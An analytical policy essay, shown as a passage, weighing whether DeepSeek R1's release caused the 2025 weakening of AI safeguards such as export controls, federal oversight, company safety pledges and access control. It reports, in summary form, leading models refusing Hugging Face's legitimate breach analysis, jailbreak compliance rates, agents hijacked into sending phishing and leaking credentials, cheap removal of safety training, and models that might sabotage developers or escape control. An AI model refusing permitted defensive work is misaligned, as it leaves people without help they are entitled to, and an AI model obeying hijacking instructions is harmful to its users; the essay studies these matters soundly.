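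A ban on increasing overall risk helps less than it seems to, because each company applies it separately. If company D's model creates a 4% chance of a catastrophe in the next year, and companies A, B and C each add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 without, the total starts at 4.3%. If A relaxes its safeguards, the total rises to 4.7%, which A might call a small change. If all three relax theirs, it reaches 5.5%, more than a quarter above the starting level. To prevent this, each company would have to account for the safeguard reductions that its own decision would permit at other companies.

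If A must announce in advance that it plans to relax its safeguards, customers, employees and officials have a chance to object, but B also gets the proof it needs to relax its own. It would help to require A to keep its safeguards for a waiting period while others respond. It would also help to bar B and C from justifying their own reductions by citing one that a competitor clause permitted. B could then point to only one careless rival, D, and the cascade would stop at A. This second rule would have no effect if all three companies' clauses responded directly to D.

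### Whether one company's restraint reduces risk

The companies defend these clauses by arguing that one developer stopping on its own achieves little. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, an unconditional pledge can make the world more dangerous, and a company that makes one may have to break it.

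The argument is most convincing for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will pick the capable model that refuses least, so strict filters on one model achieve little if an equally good model is free to download. But rival models are rarely equally good. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average. During that time, safeguards on the American model deny people an ability they can't get elsewhere, and governments can prepare.

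The argument largely fails for accidents. If C's model might sabotage its developer's work or escape human control, D's unsafe model does not make C's any safer, and the two dangers add up. Google's policy partly reflects this. Google considers what other companies do when judging whether safeguards against misuse are sufficient for release, but not when judging models that could automate AI research.

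The claim that pausing only lets others get ahead is also weaker when applied to Chinese competitors than to American ones. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy during a pause, whereas a pause by Anthropic would not hold back OpenAI in the same way.

Critics object that the clauses remove the promise in the one situation where it would matter, because companies need a pledge only when safety requires a sacrifice, and then there is nearly always some competitor to point to. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause in April 2025, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made a broader complaint about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it contains "almost no meaningful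 commitments" about releases, because the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is.

Another complaint concerns trust. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, said he would have accepted a pledge that was openly conditional from the start. But none of the Anthropic employees he had talked to over the years had told him the company would keep its policy only if others adopted something similar. The October 2024 footnote partly defends Anthropic, since it did warn of an exit. But Anthropic weakened that defence in version 3.0 by describing the earlier policy as a commitment made "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same.

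The usual remedy for a collective-action problem is a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic reached that conclusion and recommended that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether the case is good enough. OpenAI said in its own clause that careless competitors might force it to lower its safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with its request a month earlier that Washington shield it from state laws, which would have bound those competitors too.

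## What open release did to safeguards that depend on controlling access

Control of access, the fourth safeguard, works only while a model stays on its developer's servers. DeepSeek gave up that control over R1 when it put the weights online, and anyone OpenAI refused could then try R1 instead. Even a company that keeps every promise in its own safety policy cannot stop people from misusing a model that a rival has published.

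### Protections that stay behind on the server

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separates model-level safeguards, which developers train into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which run alongside the model. A request to a closed model goes to the company's servers, where a separate program can block the request or the answer. The company also knows which account sent the request. Publishing the weights gives people the model without the blocking program or the link to an account.

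| Protection | On the developer's servers | Once other people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can spot someone who asks for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time | Requests never reach the company |
| Account bans | The company cuts off users who break its rules | Users need no account |
| Updates | The company fixes a flaw once, for everyone | Each copy keeps the flaw until its owner replaces it |
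| Withdrawal | The company switches the model off | The copies keep running |

Being able to withdraw a model matters most for dangers that nobody finds before release. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to suspend them or shut them down. Two members of Congress introduced the bill in July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. A developer could not suspend or shut down copies on other people's machines.

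An openly released model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that removed a model's safety training for less than 20 cents, and a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that doing so takes minutes. Gomes notes that the experiment also worked on a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI let customers train it further. But OpenAI can inspect customers' training data and shut down the service, while DeepSeek can do neither for a downloaded copy of R1.

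A downloaded model's size limits who can run it. R1's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, enough to fill nine H100 chips, so most people who want the full model have to rent hardware or use a hosting company. A host can monitor requests and ban users just as a developer can. Control is therefore spread across many companies instead of one, and a user with bad intentions can pick the least strict. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major American provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, which was R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer. Even hosts can't control the use of smaller models at home, since free tools run compressed versions on home computers.

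The second premise, that each layer depends on belief in a large American lead, is therefore false for the practical effect of access controls. Even if every official in Washington had still believed in a two-year lead, the copies of R1 would have been just as impossible to control. The immediate loss was probably small, because R1 does not seem to have had the abilities that make access control most valuable. The loss becomes more serious as open models improve.

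### What R1 added to earlier open releases

Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models since 2023, and Mistral in France and Alibaba in China had also released open models. All of them had the weaknesses in the table, so the problem existed before R1.

R1 was the first open model to come close in ability to the best closed reasoning model. Until its release, anyone who wanted o1's level of reasoning had to use a closed service and accept its monitoring.

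DeepSeek also imposed fewer conditions than Meta, whose licence listed forbidden uses and made the very largest companies ask for permission. DeepSeek let people do almost anything with R1, including training other models on its answers. Taboga notes that R1 showed users the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual at the time, so they could copy the reasoning as well. The difference between the licences matters less for safety than it seems to, because criminals ignore licence terms, but it made R1 easier for ordinary companies to adopt and spread.

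American regulators also could not directly control a release by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, whereas Congress could have required Meta to test its next model before publishing it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes the same limit on American regulators in the case of Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory.

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In testimony to the House science committee in April 2025, Tim Fist put DeepSeek's use in March at over 800 million, compared with five billion for ChatGPT. He called the Sputnik comparison misleading, partly because the Soviet Union had kept its technology to itself while DeepSeek gave its models away.

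### How DeepSeek's models behaved in American tests

CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, according to Just Security, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In September 2025 CAISI published a larger evaluation of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks of ability, safety and other qualities.

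R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When CAISI's testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, it still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The second safety test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It measured how often agents were hijacked, meaning that they followed an outsider's malicious instructions instead of their user's. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents based on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

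Open release affects these two weaknesses differently. People who run agents want them to resist hijacking, so they have every reason to install the safest version. But someone who wants help with a crime will remove the refusals, so better safety training by DeepSeek would do little to stop a determined criminal. Such training would still matter for the many people who use a model without modifying it.

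Critics have objected to how CAISI set up the comparison. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). It described the consequences in its GLM-5.2 report, for which it tested the safety of American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese models with no added filters. CAISI warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

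A test like this shows fairly well how much easier it is to misuse a downloaded Chinese model than an American online service. It is a poor way to judge how carefully DeepSeek trained its models, because filters may account for part of the American score. Comparing DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss alone would be fairer, since both are open.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford points out that a model running on the user's own computer sends no data to anyone, whereas OpenAI's users constantly send it data. He believes CAISI attacked DeepSeek because it threatened closed companies' profits. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lent this suspicion some support by presenting CAISI's evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford is right about privacy, but a locally run model can still help its owner commit fraud. Running a model locally also doesn't make it trustworthy. The security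 company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

### Later models

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 covers ability and cost but gives no safety results. Two months later, CAISI included V4 for comparison when it assessed Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models in the test, but far more than the American ones. It also seemed harder to hijack than other open models, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. Models with published weights are therefore not inevitably easy to hijack.

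GLM-5.2 was much worse at refusing to help with hacking. It refused most plainly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack but had no stated malicious purpose. CAISI used only prompts and did not try to remove the model's refusals, so it treats its safety results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused.

The British and American institutes found a similar gap in Kimi K3 a few days before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation had no defenders, and K3's hosting arrangements limited the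 testers to a few trials. Even so, the result suggests that losing control over access had become more serious than it was with R1, since a downloaded model could now sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without human help.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusals. Just Security says Chinese developers generally do not test their models rigorously or publish extensive documentation.

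Guo and colleagues added a safety evaluation to the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said it improved greatly when R1 was combined with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. They also acknowledged that further training could undo a published model's safety. The evaluation was useful, but it came eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, and the risk-control system protects only people who use a service that runs it.

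Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments, organised by a Chinese industry association, included testing models for weaknesses and being more open about safety. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already signed the Seoul summit commitments alongside American companies. But none of the twelve companies on METR's list of published frontier safety policies is Chinese, so outsiders have no thresholds to check these developers' decisions against.

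Chinese law requires a developer to show the internet regulator that its model meets strict content rules before offering it to the public in China, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects and still help someone in another country with a cyberattack.

### OpenAI publishes weights again

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority.

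On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their licence let people modify and sell them freely. In July, Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that published weights "can't be pulled back".

OpenAI assumed that someone would try to make the model dangerous, so its researchers tried this first by training the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both areas and generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. OpenAI had also removed some material on dangerous weapons from the training data. This protection survives release better than a trained refusal, because anyone who wants to undo it has to supply the missing knowledge.

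These tests suited an open release much better than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. But they cannot show what the same weights will be able to do in three years with better training methods, and OpenAI will be unable to withdraw the weights by then.

OpenAI also compared the altered model with existing open models, including DeepSeek's, and found that it added little or nothing to what people could do in biology. Counting only the added danger is reasonable, but small increases compound over many releases. If each new open model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, ten releases could raise the danger by 63%, even though no single developer added much. Competitor clauses have the same weakness.

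Political support for access control fell, but not by much. Taboga describes open-weight releases as part of the American laboratories' response to R1, and the Trump administration's Action Plan encouraged such releases. But OpenAI kept its best models closed, releasing GPT-5 without its weights two days after the open-weight gpt-oss.

### Bans on government devices

Many governments responded to R1 by keeping DeepSeek off their own computers. Australia banned its products from government systems and devices in February 2025, and Czechia barred them from its public administration in July. Officials in both countries worried about security, and the Czech government stressed that Chinese authorities could obtain users' data. Several US states and some federal agencies adopted similar bans (AP, *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025).

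That bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would cover models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025) reports that a federal council would keep a list of such models, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption from Congress or the White House budget office. A developer could get its model off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controlled it.

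A Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going further by excluding Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

These measures protect governments and important services from the models they use. They do not restore access control, because they do nothing to stop a person who downloads a model to attack someone else.

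### The dispute of summer 2026

After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied this. The officials also discussed restrictions on private companies. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter opposed "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" and never mentioned China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

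The letter argues that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, since people can break into them or misuse them. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so the argument suited their business. Anthropic, which sells such access, did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and measures against Chinese companies that distil American models.

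Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gave opponents of a ban their best example that month. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, it tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that they refused because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and keep its sensitive data in-house. A ban on Chinese models would have ruled out that option. But American companies could also have solved the problem by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models, as some already do for security firms.

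Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to places where nobody can watch them. He cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence makes it likely that some users would evade a ban, but it does not show that a ban would increase total harm, because many ordinary companies would comply and the people most determined to avoid supervision can already run a model privately.

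Another objection to a ban is its cost. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to copy an American ban, which would fall hardest on firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate that 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Kyle Chan argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that an American ban could also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech.

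A narrower rule could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models until the models pass a safety test. It would cover much of the commercial use of the largest models, which need data-centre hardware, but would not stop a criminal who rents chips abroad. By November the administration had not restricted hosting or downloads. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models.

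Only the developer's own government can easily stop the release of a model's weights. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. He expects Chinese officials to lose their enthusiasm for publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

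## Whether DeepSeek caused the changes or only coincided with them

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a few hours later Donald Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The revocation was one of the most prominent changes to American safeguards after R1, but Trump had promised it more than a year earlier. It is similarly doubtful whether R1 caused the other changes. Federal rules, company promises and control of access to models all weakened to some degree, so the fourth premise is partly true. But the order of events can't establish the fifth premise, that these safeguards weakened because people stopped believing in a large American lead.

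### A promise from 2023

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Trump soon signalled that he would scrap it. At a rally in Iowa that December, he said he would cancel the order "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its election platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

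Trump's allies were already drafting a replacement six months before R1's release. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a plan to fund military AI and immediately review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, though the institute said the draft was not its official position.

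Trump kept his promise on his first day in office. *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and did not mention China.

He signed a replacement three days later, four days before the sell-off. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered American "global AI dominance", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He named neither DeepSeek nor China. He also wrote that the United States had "long been at the forefront" of AI and should "retain" its leadership, so he was arguing for deregulation in the belief that the country was already ahead. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the administration published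 its AI Action Plan the next day. He had therefore set the direction and timetable of federal AI policy before most investors had heard of R1.

Revoking Biden's order did less than critics of the move feared. *AI's Emerging Paradox* (Rinehart, 2025) counts some 150 requirements in the order and more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other documents from federal agencies. The duty to report ended at once, but the agencies' documents stayed in place until they were withdrawn, which was a slow process. TIME had pointed out in 2024 that a repeal might have no immediate effect on security, because most leading developers had also promised at the Seoul summit to share safety information voluntarily.

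### R1 as an argument for a decision already made

On the day of the sell-off, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Trump had rescinded the order a week earlier. Sacks claimed that Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, replies that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

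When a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development", according to a transcript published by the Internet Governance Project (2025). So it seems unlikely that he gave up safety rules because R1 had frightened him.

An argument made after a decision can still matter by making the decision harder to reverse. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that supporters of deregulation still tended to justify it by competition with China, and described DeepSeek as the most prominent of the Chinese developers closing the gap. A new president who wanted to restore Biden's reporting duty would have to answer that argument as well as those made in 2023.

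### Lobbying and Stargate

The companies that wanted fewer rules had also begun pushing for them before the DeepSeek shock. TIME quotes Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, warning in 2024 that over-regulation risked "ceding America's technological edge to competitors like China". His warning already contained nearly all of the race argument. In December 2023, the investor Ben Horowitz had said that his firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology. Trump said that California's "tech guys" had given his campaign $12 million. One of his fundraisers was held at David Sacks's home.

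Voters do not seem to have been pressing for an AI race. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The wording makes caution sound attractive, so true support may be lower. Abiri thinks the argument for deregulation persists because it suits companies that want to avoid accountability and politicians who like simple stories.

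Spending on lobbyists gives a rough test of whether R1 set off the industry's campaign. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, while Horowitz's firm went from $950,000 to $1.7 million (Axios, 2025). OpenAI then spent nearly $3 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Its spending grew more than sixfold in the year before R1 and less than doubled in the year after. Bloomberg Government traces the boom in AI lobbying to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

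Nvidia is the exception, raising its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times that year. But Nvidia wanted permission to sell chips to China, and R1 made that harder to get. None of these sums proves influence, since companies also spend more when a decision that affects them is already coming.

Stargate, the plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, is an even clearer case of coincidence. Trump announced it with the companies' leaders on 21 January, six days before the market fell. Rinehart traces it to *Infrastructure Is Destiny*, a white paper that OpenAI published in September 2024, and notes that builders were already at work on a site in Texas. OpenAI presented the project as a way to "secure American leadership in AI", so the largest AI investment of the time was part of a contest between countries before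 the shock.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

R1 could be connected with a change in three ways. R1 caused the change if it would not have happened otherwise. R1 hastened the change if it was coming anyway but came sooner or went further because of R1. People used R1 as a justification if they cited it for something they had already decided or wanted. If there is no sign of any of these, the change was unrelated.

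R1 was released on the day the new administration took office, so anything that happened that spring came equally soon after both. Timing is therefore weak evidence that R1 caused a change, though it can rule R1 out as a cause, as it does for the revocation.

Stated reasons are better evidence, but their weight depends on what the speaker had to gain by giving them. Sacks wanted a reason for the revocation and could cite DeepSeek. A company that weakened its safety policy had less to gain from naming a Chinese competitor, so its silence says little about whether DeepSeek influenced it. The best evidence is a statement made before a decision that cites R1 and asks for something the government was not already planning.

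The April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip comes close to being a change that DeepSeek caused. On 3 February, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican (2025), wrote to Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, that DeepSeek was "an export control failure". They asked him to restrict the H20, and the government did so ten weeks later. But in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, Feng and Allyn (2025) report, citing two unnamed sources, that by 9 April officials had been planning the restriction "for months". The planning might have started before or after R1's release. The sources also said that the White House had just put the plan on hold, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's club that cost $1 million a head. One of them said that Nvidia had promised to invest in American data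 centres. R1 probably hastened the restriction, but the government seems to have been undecided until the last week.

A stronger test is to compare how people responded to the same news under different circumstances. European governments also knew about R1, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models still took effect in August 2025. That comparison has a weakness, because Europe had no lead to lose. Less confidence in the American lead might reasonably change policymakers' minds in Washington but not in Brussels.

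California is a better comparison because its governor also had the US lead in AI to worry about. He still signed an AI safety law eight months after R1's release, though he had vetoed a stricter bill earlier. The obvious difference between the state and federal governments is who was in office.

The same method works for export controls, if one looks at goods unrelated to DeepSeek. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) recounts how the Trump administration extended its controls in late May to chip-design software, airplane parts and chemicals. China, which supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, had stopped exporting them, and American carmakers and defence companies needed them. In the talks that followed, the United States eased its controls on the software and the airplane parts, and by late July it had agreed to license the H20 again. The trade talks explain both the H20 decision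 and the easing on airplane parts, which R1 can't explain.

Lutnick's statements fit this. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, he told senators that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips and said "It's got to end", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). By July he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) contrasts this with the Biden administration's aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible". The trade talks gave him a reason to relax in between. DeepSeek gave him none, since the R1 update it released in May was better than the original.

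### The verdict on each layer

| | Export controls | Federal oversight | Company commitments | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State before R1** | H100 and H800 illegal in China, H20 legal, diffusion rule a week old | Developers had to report safety tests | Anthropic had a competitor exception; OpenAI had no such clause | The best reasoning models ran only on their developers' servers |
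| **Change after** | Officials blocked the H20, dropped the diffusion rule, then allowed the H20 and later the H200 | Trump ended the reporting duty and told agencies to review related rules | OpenAI added a competitor clause; Google and later Anthropic loosened promises to hold back models | Anyone could download R1; OpenAI published gpt-oss |
| **Earliest sign** | Industry opposition to the diffusion rule, early January 2025 | Trump's promise, late 2023 | Anthropic's footnote, October 2024 | Meta's Llama releases, from 2023 |
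| **Documented reason** | Burden on business, relations with allies, trade talks | Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" | One company's caution achieves little if rivals take no care | DeepSeek chose to publish; Altman thought OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" |
| **Main rival cause** | The trade war and Nvidia's lobbying | The election | Competition among American companies | Earlier open models |
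| **Verdict** | Loosening unrelated; H20 restriction hastened | Revocation unrelated; R1 used as justification | Hastened at most | Loss of effect caused; loss of support hastened |

The earliest sign of pressure to loosen export controls is in Warren and Hawley's letter. They complained that Nvidia and other companies were urging Trump to weaken or drop the diffusion rule, and cited a newspaper report of 9 January, before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published the rule. When the administration dropped it in May, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) quoted an official who rejected Biden's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". This motive is much the same as the one for the revocation in January.

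Supporters of stricter chip controls repeatedly cited DeepSeek, but the US government loosened the controls anyway. Fortune (2025) reported in July that DeepSeek's success had renewed concern about what China would do with advanced chips, even as Huang lobbied for permission to sell them. In January 2026 BIS opened the way for sales of the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and an official said that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Two weeks later the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Lutnick that DeepSeek ran on restricted Nvidia chips and stole from American developers.

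DeepSeek's influence on company commitments is the least certain. OpenAI's remark about a growing number of frontier developers would apply to DeepSeek, but also to xAI and Meta. Google's revision was due that month regardless of what DeepSeek did.

Only one cell in the bottom row contains the word "caused". It does not support the fifth premise, because the loss of control over R1's weights did not depend on what anyone believed about the American lead. The decision that such beliefs most plausibly influenced was the H20 restriction, which strengthened a safeguard.

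### Common cause or cascade

If belief in the lead was a common cause, it should have acted on each layer separately, and there is some evidence that it did. Warren and Hawley argued directly from R1 to chip controls, Sacks argued directly from R1 to safety rules, and neither argument depended on the other layer failing first. But they wanted opposite things for the two safeguards. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, predicted this division the day after the sell-off, when he told Meyer that national security officials would be much less pleased by DeepSeek than people interested in the technology itself.

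If the safeguards failed in a cascade, race framing would have spread the damage from one layer to the next, most likely from government to companies. A company that expects Washington to restrain its competitors has less need of an escape clause, so the end of federal oversight could have encouraged OpenAI to write one. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's clause came three months after Biden's order was revoked. But Anthropic wrote its exception while the order was still in force, and when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explained their revisions, they talked about careless rivals and didn't mention China. If race framing did influence the companies' policies, the wording doesn't show it.

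Framing AI development as a race is also unlikely to weaken both government oversight and export controls, because people who see it as a race tend to want less regulation at home but tighter limits on China's access to chips.

There was probably one real cascade, in which a gap in one safeguard helped to damage another, and it began long before R1. The 2022 chip rules let Nvidia sell the H800 to China for a year. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on those chips and then published the weights, which made access control somewhat less effective. Warren and Hawley make roughly this argument when they write that DeepSeek would have struggled to train R1 as effectively under prompt and well-enforced controls. The cascade did not depend on anyone changing their beliefs. The link between the two safeguards is loose, though, because DeepSeek could probably have built V3 later or at greater cost with the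 chips that remained legal.

The best-documented common cause of the 2025 changes is the presidential election. Trump controlled both federal oversight and export policy, disliked what Biden had done with each, and changed both within four months. Although the two safeguards look separate, they share a weakness that DeepSeek did not create, since one president can change both.

### What the beta-factor numbers can show

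The beta-factor model offers a way to ask how strongly a pattern of failures points to a shared cause. In the earlier example of four layers that each fail with probability 0.2, they all fail with probability 0.0016 under independence and 0.021 if one failure in ten has a shared cause. The ratio of the two is the weight of the evidence:

0.021 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 13

If all four layers failed, the evidence favours the common-cause model by about 13 to 1. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely should then be about 93% confident in the common cause.

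Now suppose that export controls held and the other three layers failed. Under independence the probability is

0.2^3 × 0.8 = 0.0064

In the common-cause model, the survival of one layer means that the shared cause did not strike, which has a probability of 0.98. The other three must then have failed by themselves, with probability 0.18 each, while export controls held, with probability 0.82:

0.98 × 0.18^3 × 0.82 = 0.0047

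The ratio is 0.0047 ÷ 0.0064, or about 0.7, so the evidence now slightly favours independence. The same person would be 42% confident in a common cause.

Whether the export-control layer held is a single judgement, but it has changed the answer by a factor of 18. It is a hard judgement because it depends on the date. In late April 2025, an analyst would say that export controls had held, because the government had just blocked the H20. In January 2026, when the H200 was open to Chinese buyers, she might well say that they had failed. In November 2026, when BIS restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, she could change her mind again.

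The model also gives odd results between the extremes. The middle column below gives the ratio for each number of failures. In the last column, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.027 instead of 0.02 but disables each layer only three times in four, so each layer is exactly as reliable as before.

| Layers that failed | Ratio if the shared cause disables every layer | Ratio if it disables each layer three times in four |
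|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the all-or-nothing version, three failures out of four count against a common cause more heavily than one failure does. This unreasonable result follows from assuming that a shared cause always makes all four fail, so that a single survivor proves it was absent. If a shared cause can leave some of them intact, three failures favour it slightly, and four favour it less strongly than in the all-or-nothing version.

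It is far more realistic to assume that a belief about the American lead sometimes fails to weaken a layer. But under that assumption, any pattern short of complete failure gives a ratio close to one, so it is almost no evidence either way. The model also can't represent a layer that got stronger, as state safety law did. The dates and the airplane parts are much better evidence than any of these ratios.

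### Why people study this episode

The 13-to-1 ratio also holds only if someone chose the episode before knowing how it would turn out. But people chose to study the DeepSeek shock because several safeguards seemed to fail at once, so the joint failure is less informative.

Suppose an analyst looks through 100 episodes, such as model releases, scandals and elections, and writes about the one in which the most layers failed. Even if the layers are independent, the chance that all four failed in at least one episode is 15%, compared with 88% if they share a cause. The ratio between the two models' probabilities therefore falls from 13 for a single episode to about 6. With 1,000 episodes, the chances are 80% and almost 100%, and the ratio is only 1.25. Picking the layers after seeing which ones moved creates the same problem.

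One check is to draw up the same list for a period without a shock. In July 2024 the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order. In September California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, in October Anthropic wrote its exception for cases where rivals are careless, and in December DeepSeek published V3 for anyone to download. The US government also tightened its chip export controls in December. Three layers were under pressure while export controls were getting stricter, which is similar to the pattern of early 2025. If R1 had come out in June 2024, all of these changes would now look like its consequences.

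Even four clear failures would point only to some common cause, which could be DeepSeek, the election, the trade war, industry lobbying or the spread of cheap reasoning methods. To single out R1, an investigator would need records of what decision-makers were planning before 20 January and what they changed afterwards. Dated drafts of OpenAI's competitor clause would help, as would the date officials began planning the H20 restriction.

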